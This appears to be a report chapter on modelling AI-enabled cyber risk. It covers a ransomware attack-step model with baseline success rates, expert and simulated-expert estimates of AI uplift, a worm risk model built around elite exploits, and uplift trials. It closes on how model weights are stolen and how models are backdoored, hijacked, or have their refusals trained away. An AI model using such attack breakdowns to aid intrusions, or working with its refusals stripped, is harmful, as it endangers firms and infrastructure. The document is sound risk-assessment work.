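The team documents its ransomware scenario most fully. In it, criminal groups of about ten people, with around $1 million in resources (OC3 on RAND's scale), attack firms with annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They get in through a known weakness in a web application, copy the firm's data and encrypt its systems. Then they demand money to restore the systems and keep the data private.

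To break this attack into steps, the team used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 "tactics", which are things an attacker may need to achieve, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. The team kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. It dropped "persistence" (keeping long-term access) because a fast attacker can do without it. It dropped "defence evasion" because attackers evade defences throughout, so the chances of the other steps already reflect how well they do it. In the end the team kept eleven tactics and assumed that two of them, scouting for targets and obtaining tools, always succeed. For the other nine it made these baseline estimates:

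| Step | What the attackers must do | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get in through the web application | 60% |
| Execution | Run their own code | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's rights | 70% |
| Discovery | Find the important machines and data | 85% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collection | Gather the data | 90% |
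| Command and control | Keep in contact with their malware | 90% |
| Exfiltration | Send the data out | 85% |
| Impact | Encrypt the systems | 80% |
| **Whole attack** | | **6.4%** |

Each figure is the chance that attackers who succeeded at the previous step also succeed at this one, so multiplying all nine gives the chance that the whole attack works. The team estimated that 10 such groups each make 200 attempts a year and that each success causes about $0.8 million in damage. It based these estimates on reports from security firms and governments and on a specialist's review. Together, these figures give a baseline risk of $102 million a year. Most of the damage is the cost of recovery. Ransoms add only about $165,000 per successful attack, because the team assumes that 70% of victims refuse to pay.

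The table also shows which steps AI could improve most. If execution always worked, the number of successful attacks would double, but perfect command and control would increase it by only about a ninth. To save time, the team did not ask experts about steps with a baseline of 85% or more. Omitting any one such step seems reasonable, but improvements to the four omitted steps could together raise the success rate by a factor of up to 1.7.

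The team combines these steps in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows what that quantity depends on. The network starts with the AI's test scores. If a user enters a higher score, the probabilities of the attack steps change, as do the other factors and the total. Where attackers have two independent ways of completing a step and can try both, the chance that at least one works is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). For example, two routes with chances of 50% and 40% give a combined chance of 70%.

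Security engineers often draw an attack tree for one network instead. The team decided against this because no single network represents thousands of firms, and experts would have had to estimate far too many numbers. Breaking an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to match to a test, as Murray and colleagues explain, but each expert may imagine a different way of carrying it out. The combined estimates may then describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

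A more important simplification is that every step either succeeds or fails, and a single failure means the attack does no damage. A gang that steals all of a firm's data but fails to encrypt anything therefore counts as harmless, even though real gangs make money from stolen data alone. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the Cl0p group was once known for both stealing and encrypting data but now increasingly just steals it. The team acknowledges that partial successes matter and says future versions should model them. Until then, the ransomware estimate probably misses some of the harm.

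### From test scores to attack steps

Nobody has measured how much AI improves a real gang's chance of spreading through a firm's network, so the experts needed indirect evidence of what the AI can do. Murray and colleagues considered several kinds. Specialists can try to get an AI to behave harmfully, or researchers can compare people doing a task with and without its help, but such studies are expensive and quickly go out of date. There were still too few reports of incidents involving AI. They were left with benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on any new AI.

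The team used a benchmark only if even the best AI systems scored well below the maximum, researchers accepted it as a good measure, and its tasks were relevant to the attack and could be ranked by difficulty. The risk models use only two of about two dozen cyber benchmarks. Cybench consists of about 40 hacking puzzles, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Its tasks had no reliable difficulty ranking, so the team had a language model rank them in four ways, combined the results and had a specialist check part of the list.

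The team then matched each factor to one benchmark. For ransomware, it used BountyBench for initial access, execution, privilege escalation and the numbers of attackers and attempts. It used Cybench for lateral movement, encryption, extortion and damage. Some of these matches are weak. The team linked ransom payments to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, but conceded that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark.

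Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means deceiving people into helping an attacker. Yet phishing, which depends on it, had the largest uplift of the nine scenarios given AI capabilities at the time. The estimators' reason was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about targets. This is sensible, but it relies very little on the benchmark scores that were supposed to ground the estimate.

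### What the experts had to estimate

For the fifth step, the team used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the scenario of ransomware against smaller firms.

The experts had to imagine an AI that could reliably solve a given benchmark task, meaning more than nine times out of ten, but could not reliably solve a harder one. They then estimated what a factor, such as the number of gangs, would be if attackers had full access to that AI. For each estimate they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. Giving the range before the confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence. With ten factors and five tasks for each, every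 expert had to give 50 estimates in each round.

Between rounds, the experts met online for discussions led by experienced forecasters. On the number of attackers, some argued that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit group, for example, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from its affiliates. Others expected newcomers to work independently and reuse old, publicly available ransomware code, though victims may not take threats from an unknown gang seriously. On the number of attempts, the experts thought AI could greatly speed up the slowest technical work, but they weren't sure gangs would want to attack more often, since that would attract more attention.

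They also disagreed strongly about extortion, and a benchmark of hacking puzzles can't settle that disagreement. Some thought AI could identify more damaging data and write more persuasive demands, especially for gangs whose main language isn't English. Others thought that whether a victim pays depends largely on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outperform the AI.

The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage, than for probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a quantity has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The team also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges for answers further from the group's average, as one would hope. The correlation ranged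 from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, which suggests that some were outliers without realising it.

Because this process takes weeks or months, the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, answered as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

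Both simulated and human experts estimated the ransomware scenario, so the team could compare their answers. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by as much as 70%. Total risk is the product of these factors, so the gaps compound, and the humans estimated a much larger rise in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same language model.

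If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. The team considers this possible. But nobody knows the true values, and nine volunteers who disagreed widely among themselves are not a reliable standard either.

### What sampling adds

The team combined all these answers using Monte Carlo sampling, although multiplying the best guesses would have been simplest. A computer picks a random value for each factor, with likelier values coming up more often, then multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the ransomware example). Each round uses values from a single expert, because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect each of them to do better.

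This gives a range of results instead of a single figure, and it handles lopsided estimates correctly. The team's best guess for the number of ransomware groups was 10, but its range ran from 1 to 40, so the true number could be much further above the guess than below it. For quantities like this, the team calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average would be 13.5, 35% higher than the best guess. Multiplying best guesses together would leave out that increase for every lopsided factor.

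The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario, at two levels of AI capability, look like this:

| AI capability | Low end (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High end (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores as of October 2025 | $9 million a year | $103 million a year | $1.7 billion a year |
| Solves the hardest tasks used | $30 million a year | $196 million a year | $2.9 billion a year |

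The $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, while the $102 million baseline comes from simply multiplying best guesses together, so the small gap between them doesn't show that AI made no difference.

In the first row, the high end is about 200 times the low end, so a reader could object that the mathematics makes guesswork look precise. The team partly agrees, calling the results illustrative and recommending against using the exact numbers for decisions. But it argues that experts can find exactly where they disagree when they use numbers instead of words such as "significant". Murray and colleagues add that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage, people can compare the prediction with actual losses from year to year.

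This defence seems right in principle, but a range of $9 million to $1.7 billion is so wide that it would be hard to disprove with any year's losses. The defence also helps much less with attacks that have never happened, such as one that causes a major blackout. For those, the main benefit is that critics can see which assumption they object to.

There is some evidence that expert review catches bad baseline figures. Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities, along with the reasons given for those three, and then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. He objected to all three false ones. But he was the only reviewer, and at least some historical data exists for baseline figures. Murray and colleagues did not test the uplift estimates in a comparable way.

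### Results for the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI.

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1 | Higher (largest uplift) |
| Data theft using bought passwords | OC2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | OC2 | Higher |
| Flooding online services with traffic | OC3 | Higher |
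| Ransomware against smaller firms | OC3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | OC3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a mid-sized electricity utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large electricity utility | OC4 | Higher |
| Espionage against a weapons maker | OC5 | Lower |

The two decreases are not good evidence that AI makes these attacks less dangerous. The simulated experts argued that the tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the high values and lowered the average even when the best guess hardly changed. The same effect reduced individual factors in several other scenarios, but increases in other factors outweighed it.

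None of the four factors contributed most across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker didn't contribute most in any of them. In the data-theft scenario, AI led to many more attacks but didn't make each one more likely to succeed. There was no consistent sign that AI helps amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse.

The summary of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists execution, impact and initial access as the attack steps with the most uplift. The results chapter adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. The pattern varied a great deal across scenarios. Initial access was among the most important steps in many of them, but it became less likely to succeed in some others.

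The two ransomware scenarios and the two utility scenarios each pair a small target with a large one, so that the team could see whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets. For ransomware, it found no clear sign of this. The number of gangs attacking small firms increased, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For utilities, the number of attackers increased more for large targets than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks increased less.

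These results all assume the worst case, in which safeguards don't hold attackers back. The team suggests multiplying the extra harm by the chance that attackers get past the safeguards. In the invented example, a one-in-four chance would reduce the extra harm from $332 million to $83 million a year. The models also leave out any improvement in defences, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

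### When AI outgrows the tests

The October 2025 results were based on scores of 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, from an OpenAI coding agent running o3. The BountyBench score was probably too low even then, because the leaderboard lacked newer models.

Turning such a score into a position on the difficulty scale also loses information. The OpenAI agent found the flaws that the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added these ranks to get 113, then worked out how many ranks, counting up from 1, could be added together without exceeding that total. The answer was 14, so the team modelled the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. An agent that sometimes finds very difficult flaws may be much more useful to a criminal gang than this implies, since the gang can try many firms and needs only a few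 to be vulnerable.

AI performance was already rising quickly when the team did its work. In May 2024 GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best-known model, solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, less than a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. By September 2026 OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity. That level is much closer to the risk models' upper setting, in which an AI solves the hardest tasks the experts considered, than to the setting labelled as current. But it is not a benchmark score, so it can't be entered directly into the network.

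The estimates don't extend beyond the upper setting, so once an AI can solve the hardest tasks, the risk model gives the same estimate for it as for a far more capable successor. The team's rule is to use only benchmarks on which the best systems score well below the maximum. When Cybench or BountyBench no longer meets this rule, the team will need harder tests and new estimates from experts, which means repeating the slowest part of the work.

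### How nuclear power and aviation handle the same problem

Most of these techniques come from industries that had to estimate the risk of disasters long before AI. The nuclear industry uses expert elicitation and Monte Carlo sampling, and the team's method of breaking an attack into necessary steps resembles fault tree analysis. American aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

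Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, which show that certain unacceptable events cannot happen under specified conditions. For AI, Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which developers would have to build risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

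The guarantees are harder to copy because engineers design an aircraft from components whose functions they understand, whereas AI developers train a model on data and have no complete blueprint of how it works. Unlike mechanical failures, cyberattacks also change as criminals adapt to defenders and the police, so last year's failure rates may no longer apply. Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe, so that protection against the most severe outcomes would not have to depend on probability estimates alone.

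## Bottlenecks and uplift: which step AI makes easier

Uplift is how much AI increases what an attacker can do or the harm done. A bottleneck is the step that most limits who can carry out an attack. Researchers need both concepts because AI help with a step that was already easy changes very little.

Suppose an attack has four steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The whole attack succeeds about 7 times in 1,000. An AI that made the first three steps certain would raise this to 10 in 1,000, a 1.4-fold increase. An AI that only raised the last step's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 would raise the attack's success rate to about 73 in 1,000, a tenfold increase.

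The bottleneck depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency may find the fourth step routine, in which case the same AI barely helps it. Once AI makes the hardest step easy, the next hardest becomes the bottleneck.

Some attacks have no severe technical bottleneck. In SaferAI's model of ransomware against smaller firms, the hardest step already succeeds half the time, and GovAI found no single narrow bottleneck in attacks on the power grid. Worms do seem to have such a bottleneck, which is largely why Halstead and Righetti chose to study them.

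### The 2017 leak as a natural experiment

A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each. Halstead and Righetti look at worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. They argue that the bottleneck for these is developing an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and they call it elite if it meets four conditions:

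- it works without the victim doing anything;
- it lets the attacker run his own code from a distance;
- it gives him an administrator's rights or higher;
- it works against more than 10 million systems.

Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is the Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA exploits. According to press reports, NSA analysts spent nearly a year finding one set of flaws and writing an exploit for it, and the agency used the exploit in secret for at least five years. The leak made it available for anyone to download on 14 April 2017. This was a natural experiment because, without any researcher arranging it, the leak removed the hardest step and left the rest of the work about as hard as before. North Korea's WannaCry followed on 12 May and Russia's NotPetya on 27 June. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use records no other major worm since 2009.

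Prices also suggest that elite exploits are harder to develop than destructive code. Brokers, who sell mostly to governments, offer $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit. Code that does the kind of damage WannaCry and NotPetya did once inside a machine sells for about $1,000. Halstead and Righetti add that if the many hobbyists and freelance hackers could develop elite exploits, they would flood the market and the price would collapse.

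The experiment was imperfect, though. The Russian group had started work on NotPetya in December 2016, and the worm could also reach machines that were no longer vulnerable to the leaked exploits. Russia and North Korea may already have had comparable exploits and preferred to save them for spying. They had less to lose by using the leaked ones, since Microsoft had issued a patch (an update that repairs the flaw) a month before the leak. Halstead and Righetti don't know which explanation is right, but either would mean that elite exploits were scarce even for states.

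States built both worms, which is more awkward for their argument. Lone hackers are far more numerous, and some presumably wanted to release something similar. One other worm, EternalRocks, appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, but it did no damage to data and its author soon withdrew it. Even WannaCry, which state hackers built, was full of mistakes, including an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. Having the exploit was apparently not enough for an ordinary hacker to launch a comparable attack, at least in the roughly three months before most users had installed the patch.

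### Capability, willingness and damage

Halstead and Righetti turn this history into a risk model with three factors. They sort attackers into five classes by the highest level of operation each can manage on RAND's scale. Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would launch one if able. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance that the class attacks in a given year. The classes then combine as follows:

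expected yearly damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Adding the five chances would double-count the years in which two classes attack. The model covers only the first major worm, because that attack would change what came after it by alarming defenders or inspiring imitators.

They made their own estimates and also surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. Each cell below gives three medians, in the order authors / experts / superforecasters, assuming AI doesn't improve further.

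| Class of attacker | At least one is willing | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist (OC1) | 99 / 90 / 99% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1 / 0 / 1% |
| Individual professional (OC2) | 85 / 85 / 99% | 0.1 / 0 / 0.5% | 8 / 0 / 7% |
| Team of ten (OC3) | 4 / 60 / 90% | 6 / 1 / 25% | 33 / 5 / 50% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran (OC4) | 4 / 57 / 18% | 33 / 27 / 70% | 100 / 55 / 95% |
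| Leading state (OC5) | 3 / 35 / 5% | 95 / 94 / 95% | 100 / 98 / 99% |

The actors at the two ends of the table have opposite bottlenecks. Some hobbyist or freelancer would almost certainly release a worm if they could build one, but none of them can. The leading states can build one but mostly don't want to release it. AI could give hobbyists and freelancers the ability they lack, but it has no obvious effect on whether states want to release a worm.

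People disagree about the middle of the table. The superforecasters thought a team of ten experienced hackers had a 25% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, while the experts said 1%. For states like North Korea, some experts put the chance at 1–5% and several others put it above 50%. On willingness, the median expert's estimate of how likely such a state was to attack was about fourteen times the paper's estimate.

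Halstead and Righetti argue that states have become less willing to release worms since 2017. Worms are hard to control, and Russia's NotPetya hit companies in Russia. Russia hasn't released another since, despite its war in Ukraine. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000, whereas targeted thefts brought North Korea $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. This seems a good argument that states won't use worms to make money. It seems weaker for states at war, because NotPetya was itself a wartime attack and a desperate government might care less about collateral damage.

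These disagreements change the result a lot. Multiplying the medians in the table gives a yearly chance of a major worm of very roughly 4% using the authors' figures, 26% using the superforecasters' and 38% using the experts'. States account for almost all of the experts' 38%. There were two major worms between 2009 and 2025, a rate of about 13% a year, but two events are too few to settle the disagreement.

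Damage is hardly easier to estimate. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on Crosignani and colleagues, who counted $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms and $7.3 billion in lost revenue further along their supply chains, for a total of $9.1 billion. That leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Extrapolating from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister gives only $2.6 billion. These estimates for a real worm differ by a factor of about four, so the cost of a hypothetical one must be even more uncertain. Halstead and Righetti think slightly different versions of the 2017 worms could have done about $100 billion in damage, and they use a range of $1 billion to $150 billion when they run the model on the survey's answers.

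### What the survey found

To measure uplift, the survey asked people how much the risk from worms would rise if a study at the end of 2025 found that frontier AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers (OC2) to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. It asked them to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

In the risk model, the expected damage from the first major worm rises by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The high end of each estimate is 10 to 100 times the low end.

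Halstead and Righetti also asked for the overall risk directly, in case their model had left something out. The median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41% if AI reached this level, about 3.5 times the figure without it. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, about three times the figure without it. Expected damage from all such worms in the year rose from $15 billion to $67 billion in the experts' estimates, and from $10 billion to $33 billion in the superforecasters'.

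Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible, because history suggests a figure closer to $1 billion a year. Someone who overestimates the starting level may still be right about the proportional change, so the threefold or fivefold increase is probably more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

Neither deserves much trust as a measurement. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, 13 superforecasters and eight experts. The second, around the turn of the year, produced the table above and had 17 respondents, only four of them experts. With four answers, the median can change a lot if one person changes their answer. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had already commented on drafts of the report. Respondents couldn't discuss their answers with each other, and most of the answers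 can never be scored because they concern a study that didn't take place.

The survey is also weaker evidence for the bottleneck than it first appears, because respondents didn't identify it independently. They had read a shortened version of the report, and the question singled out elite exploits as the thing AI would improve. They then treated exploits as important, which is still some evidence for the bottleneck.

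### What Claude Mythos did to the forecasts

The survey also asked when AI would reach this level. According to the report's summary, the median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029, though a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. These answers looked sensible at the time, because models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4.6 try to write working exploits for flaws it had found in the Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment with some of the browser's defences removed.

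In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, which produced working exploits for the same flaws 181 times. In another test it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first of them 31 minutes after the patch came out. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative.

Halstead and Righetti don't think their bar has been met. None of the exploits Anthropic described satisfied all four conditions. The closest needed no action from the victim and gave complete control of the machine, but the software it attacked runs on too few systems. The results come from the developer and have not been independently verified. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced them, whereas the survey's scenario was about moderately skilled people working alone. Such people also can't download Mythos, which Anthropic at first gave to about 150 vetted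 organisations that defend networks. Even so, Halstead and Righetti say it is hard to rule out that a freely available Mythos without safeguards would reach their bar.

Mythos therefore casts much more doubt on the respondents' dates than on their damage estimates. They expected AI to learn to write exploits much later than it did. Their damage estimates assumed that AI already had this ability, and depend on what hackers and governments would do next, which Mythos provides no new evidence about. But those estimates are more urgent now, because the ability they assume no longer looks years away.

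### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Survey estimates of uplift are a poor substitute for measuring it. The most direct way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how many succeed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology.

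In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI chatbots. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous answers) switched off.

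The researchers made the tasks hard on purpose. Participants knew what they had to achieve but received no instructions, and their only training was in safety and in using AI. They had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The people who judged success didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

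The team's preregistered main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 in the AI group did (5.2%), against five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance, but with nine successes in total, the trial could also have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

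Other comparisons favored the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks. On one core task, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. When the team split the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this sort about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so the estimate is tentative. It still suggests that very large uplift, say fivefold, was unlikely for these people with these models.

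Records of participants' questions help explain the pattern. The models gave good step-by-step guidance for routine work, but often got details wrong on another core task that depended on precision. AI users first requested materials sooner than participants without AI, but asked for the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think less of the AI's help, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

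AI seems to have made it easier to start and get through the early steps, but final success still depended on something AI couldn't supply. The trial used mid-2025 models, so we can't tell from it whether this is still true. It also tested novices working alone. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge has a different bottleneck, which AI may be much better at removing.

### What the UK institute's tests add

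AI helped novices far more with writing plans than with laboratory work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virus experiment. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet.

The 4.7-fold figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, which matters when comparing it with the 1.4-fold estimate from the laboratory. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group succeeded, which is 2.7 times the success rate. That is still a large uplift, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.8 to 7.9, excludes no effect. The two studies are consistent if the main bottleneck for novices was carrying out a plan rather than writing one.

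UK AISI has also tested how well more than 30 frontier systems complete tasks on their own. In cybersecurity, it sorts tasks by the experience a person would need. By late 2025, models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025, the institute tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

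The other trend is in the length of tasks that models can complete. UK AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert and finds the length at which models succeed half the time. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The institute gives eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace may have been faster. The figures only cover models released up to October 2025, before Mythos.

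An agent's results on single tasks may not show whether it can carry out a whole attack, so UK AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks where the agent has to link the steps together itself. OpenAI's 2025 tests, described earlier, used similar networks, and every model scored zero on them without hints.

### From a capable model to a successful attacker

A model that can do a dangerous task in a test leads to more successful attacks only if several other conditions hold. People who want to attack must get access to the model and get it to do the work they need. The task must be one they couldn't already do, and they must be able to complete the remaining steps. Defenders must also fail to use the same technology to stop them.

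The laboratory trial is the best evidence that the inference can fail early in this chain. The models scored very well on written biology tests, but their users did little better than people without them. This result does not carry straight over to cyberattacks, because in a laboratory the model can only advise and the novice still has to do the work by hand. A hacking agent can run commands itself, identify what went wrong and try something else, so its user should benefit from much more of its ability. The user still has to choose a useful target and pay for the computing, which could be expensive if the attack needs anything like the budgets behind the Mythos results.

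The remaining steps are a serious obstacle on Halstead and Righetti's own figures. Suppose AI gives an individual professional a 25% chance of developing an elite exploit but helps with nothing else. The professional still has only an 8% chance of completing the remaining steps. With 85% willingness, the chance of an attack from this class is about 1.7% a year. At $10 billion per attack, that adds $170 million a year to expected damage, well below the headline estimate. Halstead and Righetti reply that an AI able to write elite exploits would probably be good at writing worms too, since both depend on general programming skill. If it raised the 8% to 50%, the chance of an attack would be nearly 11% a year and the expected damage over $1 billion.

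Their reply is plausible, and it changes what a developer should test. A test of exploits alone is a reasonable warning sign if a model's help with the other steps rises along with its help with exploits, but it will give false alarms if only the help with exploits rises. Only a trial in which moderately skilled people try to do the whole job, safely and on an isolated network, would show which is the case.

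Some critics doubt that there are many people waiting to attack. Before 2005, when worms were easy to make, individual hackers released them regularly, and some infected millions of machines. But only four of the 17 major worms in the dataset damaged data directly, and two of those were the state worms of 2017. Many early worm authors apparently wanted to show off or cause disruption rather than destroy strangers' files. But there are perhaps a million hobbyists and between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals, and only one of them has to attack. This argument from numbers seems convincing for lone hackers, but much less so for criminal gangs, who have to worry about the police. The Ukrainian gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had drawn too much attention.

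The estimates can also be too low. A worm might do serious harm without any elite exploit, for example by combining several weaker ones or by changing its own code as it spreads. Halstead and Righetti left out these possibilities, which they say may call for alarms that go off earlier. So failing the exploit test doesn't show that a model is safe.

The risk model's largest omission in the other direction is AI's benefit to defenders. An AI that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maker. Halstead and Righetti expect the balance to change over time. AI can speed up the writing of both exploits and patches, but it does less to get people to install the patches, which they guess takes 90% of users of common software between two weeks and three months. That delay becomes more dangerous when an AI can turn a new patch into an exploit within hours. In the longer run,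 defenders have the advantage of being able to fix software before releasing it, which might begin to help after 6 to 12 months.

This suggests giving defenders the model first. Survey respondents considered a four-month head start for large software companies and vetted security researchers, followed by open release. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release, but several doubted that four months was long enough to fix so many flaws. Even a company that never released its model openly could not extend the head start indefinitely, because other developers release open models. The best of these are only four to eight months behind closed models, according to external data that UK AISI cites.

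## How an AI system can be stolen, altered or hijacked

An adversary who compromises an AI system can steal a copy of the model, alter a model that its owner continues to trust, or take control of an agent that is already running. When a company gives defenders a head start with a dangerous model, that head start ends as soon as someone steals the model.

Information security distinguishes theft from tampering by the property each destroys. Copying a model's weights destroys confidentiality, which means that secrets stay secret, while poisoning a model or hijacking an agent destroys integrity, which means that nobody has changed the system without authority. After a theft, the developer's own model works as before and the danger is what strangers do with the copy, whereas a tampered system is dangerous when its owner uses it. In *AI Integrity*, the IAPS report on backdoors and secret loyalties,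 Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that confidentiality has had some attention, largely through RAND's work, but integrity has had too little.

### Stealing a copy of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a thief would want the weights above all. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's design, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 per billion (a token is about three-quarters of a word).

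A thief first gains access through a software flaw, a stolen password, a supplier or an employee. He then widens that access until he reaches a machine that holds the weights, and copies them. RAND lists 38 routes in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them, though mostly against targets other than AI developers. The list also includes training another model on the target's outputs, which needs no break-in.

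RAND consulted experts on how likely each route is to work for a single operation at each level of its scale, if the target is an average technology company with basic security. Eight routes appear out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Banerjee and Aarne describe OC3 as about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, OC4 as about 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and OC5 as 1,000 people working for several years with close to $1 billion.

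These ratings differ from the chance that a particular developer will lose its weights, which good defences lower and repeated attacks raise. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. RAND warns that people often judge an attack by what it would cost to prepare from scratch, such as $500,000 for a way into a web browser. A state that already has the tool pays far less to use it again.

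As of 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. These leaks show that nobody can recall a leaked copy, but they are not evidence that a state has broken into a well-guarded developer.

In the worst plausible case, a hostile state or criminal group steals a model as capable as Astra, trains away its refusals, and runs it on computers the developer can't monitor. If the thief then publishes the weights, less skilled attackers get them too. The harm would depend on how much the model helps attackers. If it helps them little, the theft is mainly a commercial loss.

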